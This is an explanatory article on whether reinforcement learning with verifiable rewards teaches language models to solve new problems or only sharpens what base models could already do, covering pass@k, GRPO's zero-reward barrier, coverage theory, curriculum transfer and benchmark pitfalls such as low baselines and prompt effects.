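# Does reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks discover new solutions or only repeat what the base model could already do?

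## What would count as exploration, and what would not?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes answers like the right ones more likely. RLVR is a central step in making the "reasoning models" that companies have released since late 2024, and it raises scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks by wide margins. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. The model could usually solve some of a benchmark's problems before training, so a higher score may mean only that it now solves nine times in ten the problems it used to solve twice in ten, and that it still cannot solve any problem that it couldn't solve before.

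### How the training works

Strictly speaking, a base model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. RLVR researchers use the term more loosely, for the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Sometimes that model has already had instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and good replies.

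At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a model given the same problem twice will usually produce two different answers. One complete answer, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single rollout passes the checker. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines p with the prompt, the sampling method and any hard constraints held fixed. Changing the prompt can change p for the same model.

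The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a simple verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used equally simple checkers. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared test cases.

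DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. For each question, it sampled a group of 16 rollouts. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then changes the network's parameters to make the tokens in the four correct rollouts somewhat more probable and the tokens in the other twelve somewhat less probable.

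Nobody shows the model a correct solution in this loop. The only outside input is the mark, and the update reinforces text the model wrote itself. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) concludes that the model can learn only from attempts it has already sampled. The objective also gives no extra credit for novelty. RLVR maximizes the average of p over the training problems, so a gain of 0.1 on a problem the model already half knows counts as much as a gain of 0.1 on a problem it has never solved.

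### Counting attempts

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the average accuracy when the model gets one attempt at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k rollouts solves. If a problem has success rate p and the rollouts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems.

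*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. It tested Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three problems printed as examples had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. By the formula, at least one of ten attempts at the second would succeed about 84% of the time. The third looks nearly impossible for the model when judged by one-shot accuracy, but at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

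*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes that for a single problem, pass@k adds no information beyond p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. Over a set of problems, pass@k is informative because it depends on how success rates vary across the set. For example, ten problems have a pass@1 of 10% if p is 0.1 for all of them, or if p is 0.2 for five and zero for the other five. With 16 attempts per problem, the pass rate is 81.5% in the first case and 48.6% in the second.

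In practice nobody knows p, and an evaluator has to estimate it from n rollouts of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula above seems natural, but Chen and colleagues showed that the result is biased (on average it comes out too low). Their remedy is to take every possible way of picking k rollouts out of the n and compute the share of those picks that contain at least one correct rollout:

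1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With four rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three include the correct rollout, so the estimate is 0.5. The naive formula gives 0.44. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased and shows that no unbiased one exists when n is smaller than k. Anyone who wants an unbiased figure for pass@1024 must therefore pay for at least 1,024 rollouts on every problem.

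Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison between two models at large k needs to hold such settings fixed, or at least state them.

### Sharpening and expansion

Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.2 on five of a benchmark's ten problems and zero on the other five. Two separate training runs start from this model. Run A raises the success rate on the first five problems to 0.9 and leaves the rest at zero. Run B leaves the first five at 0.2 and raises two of the others from zero to 0.2.

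| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 29.5% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| After run A | 45% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After run B | 14% | 41.3% | 68.0% | 70.0% |

Run A raises average accuracy from 10% to 45%, but it solves no new problems, and pass@16 rises only from 48.6% to 50%. Run B raises accuracy by four points, which many readers would attribute to noise, but the trained model can now solve two problems that the base model could not.

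Run A is a case of sharpening, which means raising the success rate on problems that the base model already solved some of the time. If RLVR only sharpens, pass@1 should rise, pass@k at large k should stay about the same, and the problems the base model never solves should stay unsolved. Run B is a case of expansion, which means learning to solve problems that the base model did not solve within a stated, large number of attempts. If RLVR expands what the model can do, it should solve some of those problems, and pass@k at large k should rise unless losses elsewhere cancel the gain. Expansion predicts little about pass@1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses much the same test, interpreting a rise in pass@1 with a flat or lower curve at large k as a reshuffling of probability within what the base model could already do.

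*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of sharpening. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the base model solved 12% in one attempt and the trained model solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both reached 100%.

Wu and colleagues also compare models question by question, because totals can hide gains and losses. On one part of the LiveBench benchmark, a base model and its trained successor each solved 12 questions, but the trained model had gained two and lost two. They call the losses shrinkage. Shrinkage is a natural side effect of sharpening. As training concentrates probability on the answers it has rewarded, rare ways of reaching other correct answers can become even rarer.

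The definition of expansion includes the words "within a stated number of attempts" because a base model's chance of solving a problem is rarely exactly zero. The zeros in the ten-problem example are an idealization. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives some positive probability to every finite text its generation rules permit, including correct solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. Saying that the base model cannot solve a problem therefore always means that it did not solve it in a particular number of attempts.

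If the base model solves a problem with probability p = 0.0001 per attempt, 16 attempts will find a solution about one time in 600, 1,024 attempts about one time in ten, and 10,000 attempts more often than not. If training then raises p to 0.9, an evaluator who samples the base model 16 times will almost certainly record expansion, while one who samples it 50,000 times will almost certainly record the same change as sharpening. A claim of expansion therefore means little without the sampling budget. If all n attempts fail, we can still say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/n, or about 0.3% for n = 1,024.

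"Sharpening" also has an older, narrower technical meaning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, used it for training that shifts a model toward the answers the model itself rates most highly, with no outside feedback. They note that this process cannot create information the model did not already contain. That argument does not directly apply to RLVR, because a checker supplies outside information. It supplies only one bit per rollout, but this accumulates over hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Experiments are needed to determine whether this information leads to new abilities.

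### Exploration

Expansion is a difference between the model before training and the model after it. Exploration happens during training, when the process produces successful solutions that the base model would practically never have sampled, which the updates can then reinforce. If exploration occurs, the training record should contain later successes on problems where every early rollout failed, and the finished model should show expansion on those problems.

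A model that learns only from its own rollouts can still reach solutions the base model would almost never write, because the rollouts come from the current model, which may be some way from the base after a few thousand updates. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes once in a thousand rollouts, independently of the other. It would write both together about once in a million rollouts. If training on easier problems makes the first step routine, the full solution turns up about once in a thousand rollouts, and a large run will produce it. GRPO allows this sequence of events but doesn't guarantee it.

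Several things that people have taken for exploration do not meet the definition. A higher pass@1 does not, as run A shows. More varied wording does not either. Wu and colleagues found trained models whose token choices had become more uncertain on average while their final answers had become more alike. Even expansion is not sufficient. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which here means training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the base model's at both small and large k. The small model could solve new problems, but it learned to do so from solutions it was given.

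The clearest test for exploration uses problems that the base model initially never solves, so training has no successes to build on. Researchers sometimes call this a cold-start setting, but the term has other meanings. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" means the thousands of supervised examples on which DeepSeek trained the model before reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies "cold-start" to R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model that skipped those examples.

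### Where the question came from

The belief that RLVR discovers new solutions took hold with the first reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and credited reinforcement learning with teaching it to "refine the strategies it uses" and to try another approach when one was failing. DeepSeek's report followed in January 2025. Its journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), described a model that "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning as it rechecked its steps. Yet the same paper concludes that pretrained models already hold "substantial potential"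 for complex reasoning and speaks of unlocking it, which is much closer to sharpening. Its evidence fits both readings, because discovery and sharpening would both raise pass@1.

The optimistic reading drew on game-playing programs. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that no expert had expected, and that move has been the standard example of machine discovery since. In the slides for their conference talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had yet had their "AlphaGo Moment", and gave reasons to doubt it. They estimated that there are about 10^768 possible lines of play in Go and about 10^10,000 possible answers from a language model. Go programs can also learn from scratch, whereas a language model needs pretraining to produce any answers worth rewarding, and that pretraining limits which answers it tends to produce.

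Their paper, from April 2025, tested this suspicion by comparing base and trained models at large k. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy still wrote, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" resembling reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report from November 2026, took the other side: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Its evidence was a test costing about three dollars on one 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell. The claim fits that run, but a single run is weak evidence for a general law.

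The answer matters to people who forecast AI progress and to people who test models for danger. If RLVR only sharpens, then sampling the base model many times and checking the results gives a ceiling on what the training can bring out, at least for tasks that have a checker. Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for this ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. If RLVR only sharpens, its contribution to that speed-up should fade as one-shot accuracy nears the ceiling, until better pretraining raises the ceiling. If RLVR expands what a model can do, there is no such reason to expect a slowdown. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that tests for dangerous capabilities cover what a motivated bad actor could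 bring out of a model by fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation, but it says there is no clear point at which to stop trying. For RLVR, a ceiling from repeated sampling would give evaluators a stopping point. But if the training can exceed that ceiling, evaluators who relied on it would clear models that more training could make dangerous.

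## Why does a model that never succeeds learn nothing from its reward?

GRPO learns from a problem by comparing the rewards of several rollouts on it. If all of them fail, they get the same reward, so the problem adds nothing to the update. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call the resulting halt in learning the zero-reward barrier.

### The update when every rollout fails

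Suppose c of the G rollouts in a group pass. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, the group's mean reward is m = c/G and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Dr. GRPO, a simplified version of GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| | Reward minus mean | Then divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 − m | √((1 − m)/m) |
| Fail | −m | −√(m/(1 − m)) |

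Each rollout's share of the update is proportional to its advantage. When one rollout in a group of eight passes, Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.875 and each failed rollout −0.125. Standard GRPO also divides these values by the group's standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and −0.38, so the rare success counts about three times as much as in Dr. GRPO.

If every rollout fails, each reward is 0 and so is the mean, so the difference between them is 0. The difference is also 0 if every rollout passes, because each reward and the mean are 1. In both cases the standard deviation is 0 too, so dividing by it would mean dividing zero by zero. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the common form of the formula, which adds a small constant to the denominator and makes every advantage zero. When every rollout fails, one that went wrong in its last line therefore gets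 the same advantage as one that was nonsense from the start.

Penalizing wrong answers does not help. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0. When all the rollouts are wrong, the mean is also −1, so the advantages are still zero. If the mean were not subtracted, the update would make every answer in the group less likely, but most of the freed probability would go to other wrong answers, because the update contains no information about which answer is right.

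The difficulty is not peculiar to GRPO. Training tries to raise the success rate p, and the slope of p with respect to the network's parameters is

∇p = p × (average of ∇ log π(y) over correct rollouts y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes rollout y. Subtracting the mean makes estimates of this slope less noisy but does not change its average direction. The pull toward correct answers is proportional to how often the model already writes them.

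### How often a group carries a signal

A problem contributes to the update only if its group contains at least one pass and at least one fail. Taking away the chances of all failures and of all passes leaves the chance that a group carries any signal:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate p | G = 5 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Rollouts per useful group (G = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 57% | 81% | 14 |
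| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 83% | 97% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 15% | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.16% | about 10,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The case p = 0.2 and G = 5 comes from an experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh. Their model started with a success rate of about 20% on an easy puzzle, and with groups of five it learned the puzzle under all four algorithms they tried.

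For small p, the number of rollouts per useful group (last column) is close to 1/p, and larger groups barely change it. A group of 16 is about twice as likely to carry a signal as a group of eight, but it also takes twice as many rollouts. A problem with p = 0.001 needs about a hundred times as many rollouts per useful group as one with p = 0.2, and generating rollouts is by far the slowest part of training.

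Problems like this are common in ordinary training data. Guo and colleagues tested two models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, making 32 attempts at each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, failed every attempt at 46.6% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base failed every attempt at 25.8%. The researchers then used GRPO to train each model on only the problems it had failed. The larger model's pass@1, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, rose from 18.2% to 19.4%, compared with 32.8% after training on the full set. The small model's average fell from 16.1% to 14.7%. A model that fails 32 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 9%, so the models could probably solve some of these problems occasionally. That may be why the larger model's average rose slightly more, to 21.0%, when they doubled the group size to 16 rollouts.

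In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, because the task was far beyond the base model and every attempt in every group failed. Verma got the same set-up to learn by starting with an easier task and working up from it. Verma recommends checking before launch that some groups contain both passes and failures.

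The reward can also stay at zero because the token limit is too low. In another of Verma's runs, on a small arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward climbed to 2.96 out of about 3. A model can also be learning even if most of its steps have zero reward. Verma nearly stopped a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of its steps, but the model was learning on the remaining steps, where the average reward was 0.48. A changing loss doesn't prove that a model is learning from its reward, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting point and can change the loss even when the reward contributes nothing.

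### Why some algorithms throw uniform groups away

A group of rollouts that all pass or all fail is wasted, and the zeros it adds to the batch also make the average update smaller and noisier. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling to fix this. The system keeps drawing problems and discarding groups that are all right or all wrong, and it updates the model only when it has a full batch of mixed groups. The immediate concern was groups that all passed, because the share of problems the model solved every time kept growing during training. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to the algorithm raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

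Other teams have had mixed results with dynamic sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that training a model for Chinese school mathematics required generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that extra samples need not slow training much, because the longest rollouts usually determine how long each step takes. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, reports that dynamic sampling required substantially more computation and limited accuracy after about step 75.

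*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that discarding groups also affects correct and wrong rollouts differently on hard problems. A correct rollout on a hard problem is almost always in a mixed group, so its average advantage hardly changes. Wrong rollouts are usually in all-failure groups, where their advantage is zero, so discarding those groups raises their average penalty, by a factor of about 15 for p = 0.01 and groups of eight. The paper concludes that the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has produced, and only slowly learns to repeat the rare right one. Within any group, though, the advantages still add up to zero, so the total penalty never outweighs the reward.

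Discarding groups does not help the model learn a problem it never solves, because it only replaces that problem in the batch with another one. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes *DAPO* for this, arguing that a fixed group size biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) instead proposes sampling in stages until a correct rollout appears. If none does, the algorithm inserts a correct answer from an earlier attempt at the same problem, but no such answer exists for a problem the model has never solved.

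### How good the base model has to be

The first success therefore has to come from the model's own sampling, and the chance of that depends at first on the base model. Theorists call the relevant property coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

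C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

Here π* is the best model that the training could produce. C is roughly the number of answers someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. If π* writes a certain correct answer almost every time and the base model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is about 10,000.

Their main theorem sets a minimum cost for any algorithm in their framework. Unless the algorithm checks at least an eighth of all possible answers, it has to draw a number of samples on the order of

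min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty itself keeps C from exceeding exp(R_max/β), so coverage is what sets the price. (This simple form of the bound, which leaves out constants in the exponent, holds when the model has enough adjustable parameters.)

The proof relies on some strong assumptions:

- Training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if every layer of the network except the last were frozen.
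- The algorithm can find out about answers only by sampling them from the model.
- The goal is to maximize reward minus the KL penalty.
- Some setting of the adjustable weights produces the best model π*.

The bound applies to the number of samples, not the number of reward checks. Foster and colleagues point to an algorithm that needs few reward checks even when coverage is poor, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. SpannerSampling, which they introduce, needs few checks and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C. In RLVR, checking a mathematical answer is almost instant and generating one is slow, so the bound applies to the slower step. The support theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns answers to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, whereas coverage theory also describes how much sampling merely rare answers require.

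Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse the family of algorithms to which GRPO belongs. Their model is also linear, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the base model writes that answer with probability α, a variant of the algorithm can raise the probability to 1 − ε using about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, up to logarithmic factors. The quantity γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

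The 1/α term is manageable when the base model has some idea of the answer, but prohibitively large when it has none. A model that guesses at random among k tokens at each of N steps has α = k^(−N), so 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct token would avoid this growth, but it requires a checker that can judge unfinished answers.

A simulation with 32 kinds of prompt and answers 128 tokens long illustrates the point. For four of the 32, the base model's chance of writing the correct answer was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 samples each, the success rate on those four was still zero, while prompts that started with a higher chance of success had improved.

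### How other problems can help

These results do not rule out that a model could learn to solve a problem with no successes by training on other problems too. Foster and colleagues' lower bound uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer, so there is no other problem to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow many prompts, but their lower bound describes the worst case. In their simulation, the kinds of prompt are nearly perpendicular vectors, so the parameters that respond to one have little effect on another. A language model, however, uses the same network for every problem, and its problems often share steps.

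Suppose that problem A has never produced a success and problem B has. The update from B, written u_B, changes the parameters, and for a small learning rate η it changes the log-probability of a correct answer y_A to problem A by approximately

η × (∇ log π(y_A) · u_B)

If the dot product is positive, the update makes success on A more likely even though A contributed nothing to it. If the dot product is zero, the likelihood stays the same, and if it is negative, the likelihood falls. Over thousands of updates, a positive effect can raise p until A's own groups begin to provide a training signal. We can't determine the sign for a given pair of problems from the algebra alone, so it has to be tested.

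Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse problems that have a lot in common. Each is a chain of L steps of the same kind, and a small transformer can already carry out a single step but has to learn which one comes next. Let Δ be the probability of the right next step minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about Δ^L, and the reward changes the parameters in proportion to Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

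At Δ = 0.5, the model solves a five-step problem about 3% of the time and a 45-step problem about three times in a hundred trillion. If training on the short problems raises Δ to 0.9, it solves the long ones nearly 1% of the time. (This treats Δ as equal for both lengths, although it is somewhat lower for long problems.) The gap in difficulty matters because updates from the short problems shrink with the factor 1 − Δ as the model masters them. If it has not started to solve the long ones by then, training can plateau for a long time. In simulations, training on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems progressed smoothly from one length to the next. With only 5- and 35-step problems, success on the longer ones stayed near zero.

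They found the same pattern when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply two numbers of equal length. The model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but was still at zero after 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training set mixed all lengths from three to nine digits, accuracy on the longer multiplications rose one length at a time, each soon after the next shorter length had improved. When the training set had large gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. These figures come from a single attempt at each of 200 test problems, always taking the most likely token, so a model that scored zero could still have a small chance of success when sampled. The result also depended on the model, since Qwen3-4B-Base learned five-digit and even six-digit multiplication without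 any easier problems.

Prakash and Buvanesh provide the most direct evidence of transfer. Their task is to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of a given branch. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward, and training on those graphs alone did not improve it. A copy trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the large graphs, and training on an equal mixture of the two sizes raised this to about 85%. Mixing in graphs that were too easy did not help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a large graph and then gave an answer. When their branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to back out of a wrong branch.

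## How can a benchmark mistake existing competence for learning?

A higher benchmark score after RLVR can mislead in two ways. The trained model may be no better than the base model, and the gain may come entirely from the test setup. Or the gain may be real but consist only of sharpening, which makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A fairer test, with a better prompt, more runs or fresh problems, removes the first kind of gain but not the second.

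### Problems already within reach

The zero-reward barrier gives teams good reason to exclude from the training set any problems the model never solves. Most of the remaining problems are ones it already solves some of the time.

The usual tests have the same bias. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that with 1,024 attempts per problem, existing base models solve nearly all of AIME 2024 and of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. If a base model can solve 29 of the 30 AIME problems in that many attempts, expansion can add at most one problem, or 3.3 points, while sharpening could add 50 points or more. The gain is real, but the test has almost no problems that could show expansion, and a better prompt for the base model doesn't change that.

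An average score can hide a model's ability to solve new problems, even when the test includes problems the base model never solves. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, and the base model never solves 50 of them and solves the other 950 at an average rate of 60%.

| | All 1,000 problems | The 950 | The 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| After sharpening only | 77% | 81% | 0% |
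| After expansion only | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| After both | 79% | 81% | 40% |

Learning to solve 20 of the 50 hard problems every time adds 2 points to the overall score, while sharpening on the rest adds 20. With one attempt per problem, the difference between two evaluations of the same model can have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gain from expansion alone could be mistaken for noise. A reader who sees only the first column can't tell whether a run learned to solve 20 new problems or sharpened slightly more. A separate score for the 50 hard problems would show which of these happened.

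Average accuracy can even rise while the model solves fewer distinct problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed this without any training. It drew answers from Qwen3-4B-Base by power sampling, a slow method that favours whole answers to which the model gives high probability. Compared with ordinary sampling over eight runs on MATH-500, this raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 73.45% but lowered the number of problems solved at least once from 408 to 400. The model solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with ordinary sampling.

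### Marks lost to format

A checker gives credit only for answers it can extract. A purely pretrained model may give the right number without putting it in the required box, or run on until it hits the token limit. RLVR corrects both problems quickly because every missing answer counts as a failure.

The training log that Zhang and colleagues published for the same Qwen model allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. At the first training step, 40.8% of rollouts had no valid final answer, and accuracy on the training problems was 7.1%. At step 460, those figures were 2.7% and 50.3%. Among rollouts that did contain a valid answer, accuracy therefore rose from about 12% to about 52%. If the base model had produced valid answers as often as the trained one, with the same accuracy, it would have scored a little under 12%. On this estimate, format accounts for about 5 of the 43 points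 gained. (The estimate assumes that the rollouts without a valid answer would have been right as often as the others.)

The wrong prompt can lower a base model's score much more. Chat models expect a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's text, and a model that has never seen the template may do badly with it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template only restored the score the model could already reach without the template.

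Using the same prompt for every model doesn't make the test fair either. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models do worse without a template, whereas Qwen2.5-Math base models may do better. The paper recommends choosing the settings that suit each model and keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

A model can also score higher by answering questions it used to leave blank. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two DeepSeek models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions without a usable answer, and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. R1's accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest. But on the questions both models answered, R1 got 34.6% right and V3 got 27.5%, so answering more questions explains only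 part of R1's advantage.

### The first two tokens

A base model can sometimes match its RLVR-trained version when its answer starts with different words. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the best opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RLVR-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RLVR-trained version.

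The openings contain no hint about any particular problem, and Wang and colleagues chose them without looking at correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the base model was most likely to write, tried each on 30 training problems with 16 attempts per problem, and kept the one that led to the most agreement among final answers. They used that opening for every problem on every benchmark.

Their explanation is that the model learned to associate certain openings with careful reasoning. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material. To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. When answers opened with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model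 trained on the unedited sample.

RLVR makes the model more likely to produce these openings without being given them. During training, the probability of starting with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and the probability of starting with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. When Olmo's base model continued openings that the trained model had written, it matched the trained model's accuracy. Longer answers don't explain the effect, because some other openings produced answers twice as long, and their accuracy was lower than the base model's with no cue.

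For Olmo on MATH-500, then, a two-token change to the baseline removes the whole gain. Changing the opening accounts for less of the gain on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues began each of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers with "Alright" on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, compared with 19.3% after RLVR, so the opening accounts for about 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from choices the trained model made later in its answers. Whether an opening helps also depends on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, and "Alright," did not improve Qwen3-14B's score on a coding benchmark.

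### Baselines that were too low

If a paper underestimates the base model's score, it overestimates the gain by the same amount. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with official figures for the same models or with standardized tests by other researchers. Chandak and colleagues conclude that for most of the papers it is unclear how much the method improved the model. In several cases the trained model scored below a properly measured base model, so there may have been no gain.

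*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several deliberately bad ones. In that paper, the model's score on MATH-500 before training was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. The table subtracts this difference from the gains that the paper first reported.

| Training signal | Reported gain (points) | Gain over a 64.3% baseline (points) |
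|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| A single training example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The higher baseline almost removes the gain from rewarding format and roughly halves the gain from rewarding correct answers. Another of the seven papers reports training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives the reported MATH-500 scores as 36.0% before training and 73.6% after. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which would cut the gain from about 38 points to 22.

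This kind of correction re-measures only the starting model. A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, which would make the true gain larger than the one in the last column. Finding out requires testing both models under the same conditions, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained weights.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three other models that researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the same conditions, the three models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model. That gain is substantial, but it is about half of what *Spurious Rewards* reported from rewarding correct answers. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the base model scored 82.9%.

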